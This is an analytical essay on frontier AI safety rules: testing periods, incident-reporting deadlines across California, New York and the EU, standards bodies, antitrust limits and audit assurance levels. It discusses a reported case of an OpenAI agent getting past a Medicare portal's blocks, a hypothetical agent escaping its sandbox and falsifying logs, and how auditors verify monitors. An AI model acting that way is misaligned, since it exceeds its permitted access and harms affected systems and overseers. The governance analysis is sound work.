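The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), from working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others, describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most severe risks and test methods. Outside evaluators should also get adequate time, but a developer can do without them if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The 20 days are an example in an appendix, so a developer could argue for fewer. The transparency rules in the California and New York laws set no minimum testing time.

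Four weeks is a long time at the current pace of releases. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and cancelled its update, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after poor results in internal safety tests. A four-week test that began on the day of Astra's release would still have been running when OpenAI cancelled the update. The cancellation also shows why testing has to finish before release, since OpenAI had the results while it could still change its plans.

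Sometimes outside testers get no time at all. Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, which Fladgate describes as a first for a major model. The UK's testing arrangement is voluntary.

The public may never learn how many days testers had with a model. California requires large developers to summarise how far third parties were involved, but not for how long. Under the Code of Practice, developers report to the European Commission's AI Office on the resources they gave evaluators, but they can leave this out of any public summary. A standard could fix this with little effort by requiring developers to publish two dates for each outside tester: when it got access to the release version and when it delivered its findings. The version matters because developers could otherwise count four weeks with an early model and one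 day with the final one as a month of testing.

Internal use gets less attention than release. The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, but only lighter tests at chosen points during development. California and New York require large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A developer could therefore give an untested model to thousands of its own staff, or run it as an agent on the open internet, without violating any minimum testing period.

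### Documents on release day

Publication is the easiest of the four to check. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. If they materially change their safety framework, they must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. New York's rules on both points are the same.

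In the EU, developers should give the AI Office the full report by the time the model goes on the market. The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer sends an interim report and the Office thinks it is acting in good faith. A developer that meets these conditions could deliver its full European report three weeks after launch and still comply, but it would break California's rule if it published there a day late. The Code sets no date for the public summary, which is required only where it's needed to assess or reduce the risk.

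Even a same-day rule depends on what counts as release. California's law covers making a model available to a third party for use, but not giving access mainly for development or evaluation. A preview for 50 paying customers would count, but a developer might be tempted to call it an evaluation. The law also leaves it to each large developer to explain in its framework when a modified model is different enough to need a new report. A common standard would have to settle both points, or two developers could release similar upgrades and only one would have to publish a new report.

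### Three sets of incident deadlines

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gave New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act its final form. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the EU Code is voluntary and that a company can show in other ways that it meets the EU AI Act. But the duty to report serious incidents comes from the EU AI Act itself.

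| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to the weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
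| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours from determining that it happened, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Both states, urgent cases | Any of the above that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days from awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
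| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days | Same |

Both American laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

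The events that start the clock differ as much as the time limits. If the clock starts at "discovery", a developer can say that it was still investigating. New York's second trigger, reasonable belief, makes that harder, and the Code similarly covers a link that the developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood".

Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment and breaks into a French hospital's network. All three rules cover its developer, whose staff see clear evidence at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027.

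| Rule | If nobody is hurt | If a patient dies as a result |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably no report | 16 March |
| New York | Probably no report | 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| EU Code | 6 March | 6 March for the breach, 11 March for the death |

Other details could change these dates. If the agent was still inside the network and endangering patients, the developer would have 24 hours under both American laws. If nobody was hurt but the agent had falsified its logs to hide from the developer, the American rules on deception might apply. If the attack permanently disabled the hospital's systems, the Code's two-day limit might apply as well. Comparing the deadlines alone would be misleading, because New York has the shorter deadline for a death but may not require any report of a harmless break-in.

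### The Medicare portal

A break-in on 18 June 2026 tested these rules. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation got past blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

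OpenAI found the break-in during a review in August and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. That was 84 days after the access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The exact date of the discovery isn't known, so the email could have come anywhere from 10 to 40 days after it. California's deadline falls within that range, so we can't tell whether the email was soon enough to meet it.

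Citing emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. This narrows the delay to between 29 and 40 days, longer than any deadline in the three texts.

| Deadline | How far OpenAI's notice exceeded it | Would the rule have covered the event? |
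|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 26 to 37 days | No, the law was not yet in force |
| EU Code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 24 to 35 days | Arguably |
| California, 15 days | 14 to 25 days | Probably not |

California's law probably wouldn't have applied because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agent evaded the portal's blocks, but the published accounts don't describe it deceiving OpenAI. New York's law, had it been in force, probably wouldn't have covered the event for the same reasons. The Code is the most likely to apply because it covers cyberattacks without requiring an injury. But the breach has to be "serious", and Australian officials rated this one as low impact. It is also unclear whether the Code would cover an internal model that broke into a website outside Europe.

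Even if all three rules had applied, they would have required OpenAI to report to authorities in California, New York and the EU, but not to tell Services Australia. A common standard needs a separate deadline for telling the victim, who is often the only one able to fix the vulnerability.

A reporting deadline also needs to specify where to send the report. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. Services Australia has also missed its own deadlines, processing only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025, according to an audit described in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

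Reporting deadlines do not shorten the time it takes a developer to discover an incident. Of the 84 days, between 44 and 55 passed before OpenAI noticed the break-in, which it found by reviewing billions of past runs. A standard could require developers to check the logs of agents with internet access within a fixed time, say 14 days, and to record when anyone first flags a problem. An assessor could then compare these records with the incident report.

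The government ordered a Rapid Review by several agencies and released its 18 recommendations on 10 November. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) says the review recommends considering mandatory reporting, within set time limits, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. Those categories fit the Medicare case much better than a threshold of 50 casualties does. The government accepted the recommendations and plans to legislate, but it hasn't yet said how many days developers will get to report.

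### Fast reports and complete ones

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This is a reasonable argument, because after 72 hours a developer may know that an agent reached a server but not what it read, why it did so or whether it did the same elsewhere. A report sent at that point may be incomplete or wrong, and writing it may take people away from the investigation. New York's 72-hour limit was among the most contentious points in the negotiations over its law, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

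Authorities can also receive more reports than they can read. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents. If only 10,000 a year required a report, an office would receive about 40 every working day. Australia's minister for government services said hoaxes were a problem in the inbox OpenAI used, so staff already had to pick out the real warnings.

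The usual solution is to report in stages. Under the Code of Practice, the first report covers the dates, harm, model, chain of events and response so far, as far as the developer knows them, and notes anything still unknown. The root cause analysis can come later. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after resolving the incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the AI Act also allows an incomplete first report for high-risk AI systems. California and New York ask for a short, plain statement and let developers amend it later, but don't require updates.

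Most of OpenAI's defence does not hold if companies can report in stages. OpenAI could have told Services Australia in mid-August that an agent had found a way to run instructions on the agency's server, and said later whether the agent had seen patient records. Services Australia took the portal offline five days after the email arrived. If it had acted as quickly on a warning on 12 August, the portal would have been offline on 17 August, 29 days earlier than it was.

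It doesn't solve the problem of volume, because every incident then produces several reports. It would be better to sort incidents by severity, as the Code does, and let developers report minor ones in batches. Near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, would suit batches well. The Code sets no separate deadline for them and calls for data on them only when they seem connected to a serious incident.

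Early reports may also expose a developer to legal action before it knows what happened, which gives it a reason to keep those reports vague. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Rapid Review recommended exploring protections like Australia's, which limit how authorities can use some information against the company that volunteered it. Such protection seems sensible for the facts in a prompt report, as long as it doesn't excuse the conduct itself.

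OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour on 16 September. A government staffer, citing news coverage, wrote that OpenAI would publish incidents ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", where, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI promises an initial notice "as soon as possible". The cases that matter most to outsiders therefore have the vaguest time limit. Announcing an open security hole helps attackers, which can justify delaying publication but not delaying a private warning to the system's owner.

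### Repairing the fault

The reporting rules in the three texts set no deadline for fixing a problem. Under the Code, an incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken measures to remedy the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The 60-day period for submitting the final report starts only then, so a developer that is slow to fix the problem gets longer to explain its cause, although it must keep sending updates.

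A fixed repair time is hard to choose because some faults take much longer to fix than others. Turning off a server takes minutes, while changing how a model behaves may take another round of training. The Medicare case involved two faults. Services Australia dealt with the hole in its portal by taking the portal offline on 15 September, but only OpenAI could fix the agent's tendency to work around a refusal.

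Testers need more than one clean run to check the second kind of repair. As with safeguard tests, they may need thousands to show that a rare failure has become rarer. They would also need access to the corrected model and a safe copy of the original task.

A standard could set one limit, in hours, for containing the danger and another for removing its cause. Fladgate reports an incident on 20 September in which an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. The developer would have missed a one-hour limit, regardless of what the model did in that time. Within a few days of discovering the underlying fault, the developer could set its own deadline for fixing it and explain that deadline to the authority. It could also keep the affected model restricted until an outsider has repeated the test.

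## Agreeing on a standard without a shared institution

Every requirement discussed so far depends on a choice, such as whether developers get 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident. No institution can make these choices for all frontier developers, so companies and governments are trying several ways to agree on a standard at the same time.

| Route | Who writes the text | How long it takes | Who can join | How the text changes |
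|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Experts from member companies | Months for a report | Frontier developers the Forum admits | New reports, after which each company edits its own framework |
| Formal standards (ISO/IEC, CEN and CENELEC) | Experts sent by national standards bodies | Usually 18 months to three years | National bodies, and companies or researchers through them | Formal revision, with a review at least every five years |
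| Open specification | A group of maintainers, using proposals from anyone | Weeks or months | Anyone | A new version whenever the maintainers approve one |
| Planned industry authority | A working group from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Launch hoped for by early 2027, standards later | Undecided | Undecided |
| Paris declaration | Governments, companies and researchers | Signed in a day, with the technical standards still to come | States, companies and civil society groups that endorse it | No stated procedure |

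### Convergence through the Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Experts from its member companies compare what they do and write reports on good practice, and each company then decides whether to change its framework. Companies can agree easily because none of them has to give up a rule, but this also limits what the agreement can achieve.

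In December 2025, six companies had frameworks with all nine of METR's common elements, and five of those companies belong to the Forum. The Forum may deserve some of the credit, but G42 included all nine elements without being a member, and all six companies had also signed the Seoul commitments.

Members agree much less on numbers. More than two years after the Forum began, their frameworks still used different baselines for judging how much help a new model adds. Suppose five members allow a model to raise novices' success rate by up to 5, 8, 10, 10 and 15 percentage points. Every member's limit is then 15 points or less, and all five could endorse a report describing that as common practice without changing their own limits. A common limit of 5 points would require four of them to tighten their rules, and the Forum has no power to make them do so.

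The Forum's agreement on sharing threats and vulnerabilities is probably more useful in the short run. A developer that hears about a new jailbreak from a rival can start fixing its own filter that day, even if the two companies never agree on a threshold.

### Formal standards and open specifications

Formal standards have much wider support by the time they are published. In ISO, each participating country has one vote. A draft passes its main ballot if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 countries vote, eight can block a draft. Drafters therefore have to address objections from small groups of countries, which takes time but makes it harder for one country's companies to write the rules for everyone. The American and Chinese national bodies both take part in the ISO and IEC committee on AI, although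 neither government signed the Paris declaration.

Slow standard-setting is a serious problem for frontier AI, as ISO and IEC's work on red teaming shows. The European Commission had independent experts draft the Code of Practice for general-purpose models between autumn 2024 and July 2025 instead of waiting for CEN and CENELEC. Hundreds of companies, researchers and civil society groups contributed comments.

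Existing formal standards also leave out most of what a frontier standard needs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's comparison of company safety frameworks with risk-management standards is useful because the two kinds of document have different gaps. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, sets out a sequence of steps: establish the context, identify the risks, analyse them, compare them with the organisation's criteria, treat them, and keep monitoring. But the organisation chooses the criteria, so two developers could follow every step and reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one used the tools available in 2021 as its baseline and the other used those available today. Company frameworks name specific dangers and thresholds, but they are often vague about who has to approve a decision and what records the company keeps.

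A formal standard could therefore define the steps, roles and vocabulary, and refer to a separate document for thresholds and tests. Standards bodies already use such references. An undated reference points to the latest edition, so the thresholds can change without a new international ballot. The objection is that countries would be approving future changes they haven't seen, made by a body in which they may have no vote.

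An open specification is one way to write that faster document. Its maintainers publish the text, anyone can propose a change, and developers can adopt a new version as soon as it appears. OpenAI backs the Appia Foundation, which takes this approach. Open specifications work well for things like the format of an agent's logs or the fields in an incident report, because developers can try them and quickly see what breaks. They are less suitable for safety thresholds. Raising an acceptable failure rate from 1% to 2% doubles the number of failures the standard allows, though the edit may look small. Anyone who dislikes a rule can also copy the text and change it, which could leave two rival versions with similar names.

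### What the Paris text commits its signatories to

AI firms agreed on the Paris declaration much faster because it postpones the hard choices. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration contains no shared risk limits. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

Some of its promises are fairly specific. In the version from the Government of the Netherlands, developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which goes further than rules that start at release. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold test results and red-teaming methods. These steps would help outsiders compare developers even without an agreed pass mark, but the text doesn't say who will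 design the format or when.

The promise on outside testing is weaker, because developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outsiders little access could argue that it already complies. Another clause requires strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. If Canada and France recognised different standards, a developer could have different obligations in each country under the same declaration.

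The signatories also want to classify incidents in the same way and share information about serious ones. They agreed to explore whether a formal mechanism for cooperation would help and what it might cover, but did not agree to create one.

Governments have published slightly different versions of the same declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need immediate results. The French and Dutch versions add verification. The Japanese company Sakana AI is on Canada's list of signatories but not on the Dutch one. These differences matter little in a declaration of intent, but a technical standard needs a single official text with a version number. Otherwise, two developers could follow different rules and both claim to comply.

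### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The plan for an industry body comes from a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. He thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, was probably only a few years away. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Hassabis wanted the United States to lead a standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American brokers, which works under government oversight.

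Hassabis expected most of the funding to come from industry, because the body would need to hire excellent technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. This is a practical argument for the FINRA model, since a public office with a budget as small as CAISI's would struggle to compete with frontier developers for staff or computing power.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI first tried to set up a body with government involvement. A draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration, Stan reports. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

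Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing an AI safety standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, later confirmed the talks. By 24 September the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

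The reported tasks of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI are to:

- support third-party safety tests before models are deployed
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turn the developers' earlier voluntary commitments into specific practices
- set qualifications for independent auditors

The Authority could make the most difference by turning voluntary commitments into specific practices, because it could replace the thresholds each company chose under the Seoul commitments with shared ones. But its reported tasks don't include coordinating a slowdown, the most ambitious part of Hassabis's proposal.

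The working group hasn't decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up, and some want the Authority to supplement CAISI's tests. Without a clear division of work, a developer might have to give two organisations access to the same model, or might choose whichever result it preferred.

The Authority's scope is also unsettled. It would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. 李 reports that the working group doesn't expect the first round to include Meta or the many developers of open models, though their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. Starting with the companies that volunteered seems reasonable, but a developer that joined later would face rules its competitors had written, possibly including the rule that made its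 models subject to the standards.

The candidates for senior roles come from both American parties and include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, are possible scientific advisers. The companies hadn't yet approached everyone on the list. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so if he were appointed, the Authority would have to manage a conflict of interest from the start.

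A report in October said that the Authority had formally launched, but no reliable source had confirmed this as of December 2026, so the Authority is best treated as a plan. Its powers over a company that broke its rules are also unknown.

### Who should write the rules

The case for coordination is that competition can push every developer into a choice none of them wants. Suppose two developers are deciding whether to spend four weeks on safety tests. The table shows one developer's profit in invented units.

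| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 10 | 7 |
| Developer skips the tests | 12 | 9 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns 2 more by skipping the tests. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip and each earns 9, when each would have earned 10 if both had tested. A common standard that both trusted would let them choose the better outcome. Without one, they end up in roughly the "race to the bottom" that Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators with permanent access to developers, coordination among developers on safety standards, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.

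Amodei prefers regulation to voluntary agreement. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he says regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective way to slow development, because it would also cover those that won't cooperate. The Decoder reports that in June he called for mandatory third-party tests and a government agency that could block dangerous models, much as aviation authorities can ground aircraft. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes principles for legislation. He seems to see coordination among companies mainly as a way to make progress until laws are in place.

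According to Fladgate's summary, Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Suppose that, in the example, a developer that skips the tests also loses 4 units on average to lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. Skipping now earns 8 if the rival tests and 5 if it doesn't, so testing is better either way and the companies don't need an agreement. Each company also knows its own models best, and separate approaches make it less likely that every developer will make the same mistake. The White House accord partly follows this approach. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes internal controls that each company sets up, with an outside auditor.

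The disagreement is largely about how much of the harm a developer would have to pay for. If a coding agent deletes customers' files, its developer will quickly lose customers. An epidemic caused with a model's help could do more damage than any company could pay for, and investigators might never trace it to that model. Zuckerberg's argument therefore seems sound for everyday reliability but weak for the severe harms that most shared standards are meant to prevent.

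Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails. His objection, quoted in The Straits Times, is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". He accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

Gomez's worry is easiest to see with compliance costs. A $20 million assessment takes 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $200 million. A rule can also favour one way of doing business. For example, if developers had to be able to switch off every copy of a model, a company that runs its models on its own servers could comply, but one that lets people download the weights could not. There might be a good safety reason for such a rule, but the companies that benefit from it shouldn't be the only ones to judge that reason.

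Karpf (2026) makes a similar point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* about Anthropic, which he describes as winning the AI race while preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help the company keep its lead even if Amodei's concern is sincere. This is a good reason to want outsiders involved, but it isn't evidence that the risks are small or that a particular safety rule is wrong.

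Others want governments to write the rules. A government can apply them to companies that refuse to join, demand evidence from those companies and answer to voters for the result. Australia plans to do this with legislated AI standards and a new regulator. Piper Alderman lists the planned duties, which include security controls, independent evaluations and a published safety framework. Companies would also have to respond to updated standards as the technology changes. But the government hasn't yet said which companies or models the law will cover. Legislation also takes time, and if every country writes its own rules, developers could face dozens of different standards.

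### What antitrust law allows

Any agreement among rivals also has to comply with competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. This rule does not cover a developer that decides on its own to delay a model, or to cancel one, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal "per se", without looking closely at their effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Technical standards usually fall into this second group because they can help buyers compare products and let products work together.

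| Agreement among developers | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| Use the same form for incident reports | Normally lawful |
| Warn each other about jailbreaks or attempts to steal weights | Normally lawful if they don't also share prices or business plans |
| Run the same safety tests and publish the results | Normally lawful |
| Certify models under a standard open to everyone | Usually lawful, but riskier if the rules exclude rivals without a good safety reason |
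| Hold models back until they pass a shared test | Less certain, because the agreement can delay products |
| Stop improving models beyond a shared limit | High risk, because it resembles a limit on output |
| Agree on prices | Illegal whatever the reason |

OpenAI's idea of common capability limits would carry a high antitrust risk because it would stop developers from competing to build better models, a form of competition the law also protects. Supporters could argue that this isn't an ordinary output limit, since developers could still sell as much as they liked and would compete on price. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a coordinated and verified pause of the kind Anthropic has raised, and warns that antitrust law might prevent it.

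A safety motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful, and Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers would have a better argument if their agreement addressed a specific danger and lasted only as long as necessary, but a court might still tell them to take the argument to Congress.

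Talking can be legally risky even if nobody signs anything. If executives from three companies discuss a limit on training and all three then stop at about the same point, a court could infer that they had made an agreement. Musk's suggestion that rivals test each other's models before release has a related problem, since the testers would learn what a competitor was about to sell. An independent tester could report the safety results to everyone and keep the rest confidential.

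Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver to reduce these risks. Fladgate describes it as a narrow waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety standards. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says it would let them discuss joint limits on the pace of development. This difference matters because developers can do much of the coordination on safety standards without a waiver, while discussing joint limits on pace comes much closer to an output limit.

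Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that asked for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

Companies can reasonably reply that fear of antitrust investigations may discourage even clearly beneficial work, such as joint safety testing, as Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. A company's lawyers may advise against a meeting that would probably be legal, because losing a private lawsuit means paying three times the damages. Clearer rules would help without permitting companies to jointly slow development.

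An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance saying they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies could do this quickly, but the guidance wouldn't stop private parties or state governments from suing. Only Congress could exempt developers from those lawsuits. Congress could also set the capability limit itself or authorize an agency to do so. Developers would then be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with their rivals.

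None of the four tasks reported for the Standards Authority appears to need a broad antitrust exemption. The companies could start on incident forms and auditor qualifications now, as long as they followed careful procedures. Antitrust law explains the lack of an agreed pause much better than it explains the lack of common tests.

### Membership, voting, funding and revision

Those procedures matter legally as well as politically. For example, a standard is more likely to be acceptable under European competition guidelines if anyone affected can help set it, the process is transparent, companies are free not to adopt it, and everyone can use it on fair terms. An invitation-only body run by three market leaders would have more trouble meeting those conditions.

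Companies could join and vote before their models reach a capability threshold, and take on the duties only once they reach it. Admitting companies only at the threshold would be the simplest rule, but they would then have no vote until the rules applied to them, which is too late to influence those rules. Customers, independent researchers and open-weight developers could also have seats. Information that would help an attacker, such as a working jailbreak, could go to a smaller group with security clearance.

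Open membership can also let one interest group pack a vote. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was due to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. Steel conduit makers recruited about 230 new members to vote against it, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later held that following the association's rules didn't shield the largest steel conduit producer from antitrust liability. A body for frontier AI could prevent this kind of packing by giving each interest group a fixed share of the votes.

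The voting rule can matter more than the number of members. Suppose three founders each pay $25 million a year, five smaller developers each pay $5 million, and new rules need a two-thirds majority. If votes are proportional to payments, the founders have 75% and can pass anything they agree on. If each company has one vote, the founders have three of the eight. They can't pass a rule alone, but they can block one, because passing it takes six votes and the other developers have five. Adding nine outside members with one vote each would raise the total to 17 votes and the two-thirds threshold to 12. The founders could no longer block a rule alone, and the outside members would still need the support of at least three developers to pass one.

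Funding gives companies a different kind of influence. Matching the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute would cost roughly $80 million a year. If three companies split this equally, each would pay about $27 million, and one that disliked a test result could threaten to leave and withdraw a third of the budget. Members could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance. They could also pay according to revenue, which would be easier on small developers but make the body depend even more on the largest ones. In either case, the people who decide whether a model passes shouldn't negotiate the fees.

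Frequent revision keeps a standard useful, but it also gives members repeated chances to weaken it. A sensible compromise would be to set different amendment rules for different parts of the text. Changes to definitions and voting rules could require a two-thirds majority and a long public comment period. A technical committee could replace broken test questions within days if it published its reasons and kept the new test about as hard as the old one. The committee could also tighten a threshold immediately after a serious incident, but the change would expire after six months unless the full membership approved it. Loosening a threshold would always require a full vote, and members whose models had just failed it could be barred from taking part.

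## Checking whether a developer meets the standard

A developer can vote for a rule and then break it. Breaches are hardest to find when the rule covers what happens inside a company, because the company holds nearly all the evidence. For example, one rule requires developers to have certain safeguards in place before their own staff start using a model that has crossed a capability threshold. If a developer broke that rule, its customers would probably never find out.

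### One claim in six steps

Suppose a developer's new model has crossed a threshold for cyberattacks, and the developer says the required safeguards were in place before internal use began. An assessor has to define the claim, agree on access with the developer, gather and test evidence, report the result and follow up. The details below are invented.

The claim is too vague to check. "Safeguards" could mean many things, and internal use might begin when the first engineer types a prompt or when the model starts working as an agent on the company's code. A better version would be that staff outside the testing team first got access at 9 a.m. on 2 March 2027, and that from then on a monitor checked every agent run and no more than 40 people could copy the weights. The assessor could test this version by looking for earlier use by those staff, an unmonitored agent run or a forty-first person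 who could copy the weights.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. If the developer chooses all those claims, it can leave out the ones it would fail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should be able to set their own criteria and widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

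The assessor needs access to records, because testing the model can't reveal when people started using it. These records include the log of requests to the model, the history of the monitor's settings and the list of accounts that can reach the weights. The assessor also needs to talk to the engineers. Brundage and colleagues include the allocation of computing power among the things auditors might see, which would be useful here. If 500 chips were serving the model in February, someone was probably using it before March. They suggest that only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

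The assessor then compares records kept by different teams. Suppose the request log shows that some researchers ran the model as a coding agent on 26 February, four days before the official start. The researchers say they considered this testing, but they weren't on the testing team. Under the definition fixed at the outset, it therefore counts as internal use, and the claim is false for those four days.

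To test the evidence, the assessor has to find out whether the monitor worked after 2 March, since the settings only show that someone had switched it on. The assessor could pick 300 of the first week's 40,000 runs at random and check that each has a verdict from the monitor. If all 300 do, the monitor probably covered at least 99% of runs, although it could still have missed up to 400. The sample has to come from the request log, because the monitor's own records would contain only monitored runs. The assessor could also plant a few runs with known misbehaviour and see whether the monitor flags them.

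The assessor would report that the claim was false for four days and well supported afterwards, and explain why. Brundage and colleagues would let the developer correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. The public might get a shortened version of the report, with the full one going to the company's board and sometimes a regulator. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but not for a missed date, because the developer can't fix it afterwards.

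To follow up, the assessor would check that staff can't run the developer's next model until its monitor is on. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, so they want each finding to list its assumptions and lapse when one stops being true. A new version of the monitor would make the original finding lapse.

### Four levels of assurance

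Two assessors could both report that the claim was true after 2 March, even if one had read a summary from the developer and the other had spent months examining its logs. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The last two columns of the table apply the levels to the invented example.

| Level | Access and reliance on the developer | What the auditor could establish | Deception the auditor could miss |
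|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the developer, and mainly covers a particular system | The records supplied fit the claim, and the monitor works on the version tested | A log with the February runs deleted, or a second copy of the model that nobody mentioned |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the developer's statements, and a view of the whole company | Records from several teams agree on the dates | Several teams altering their records to match |
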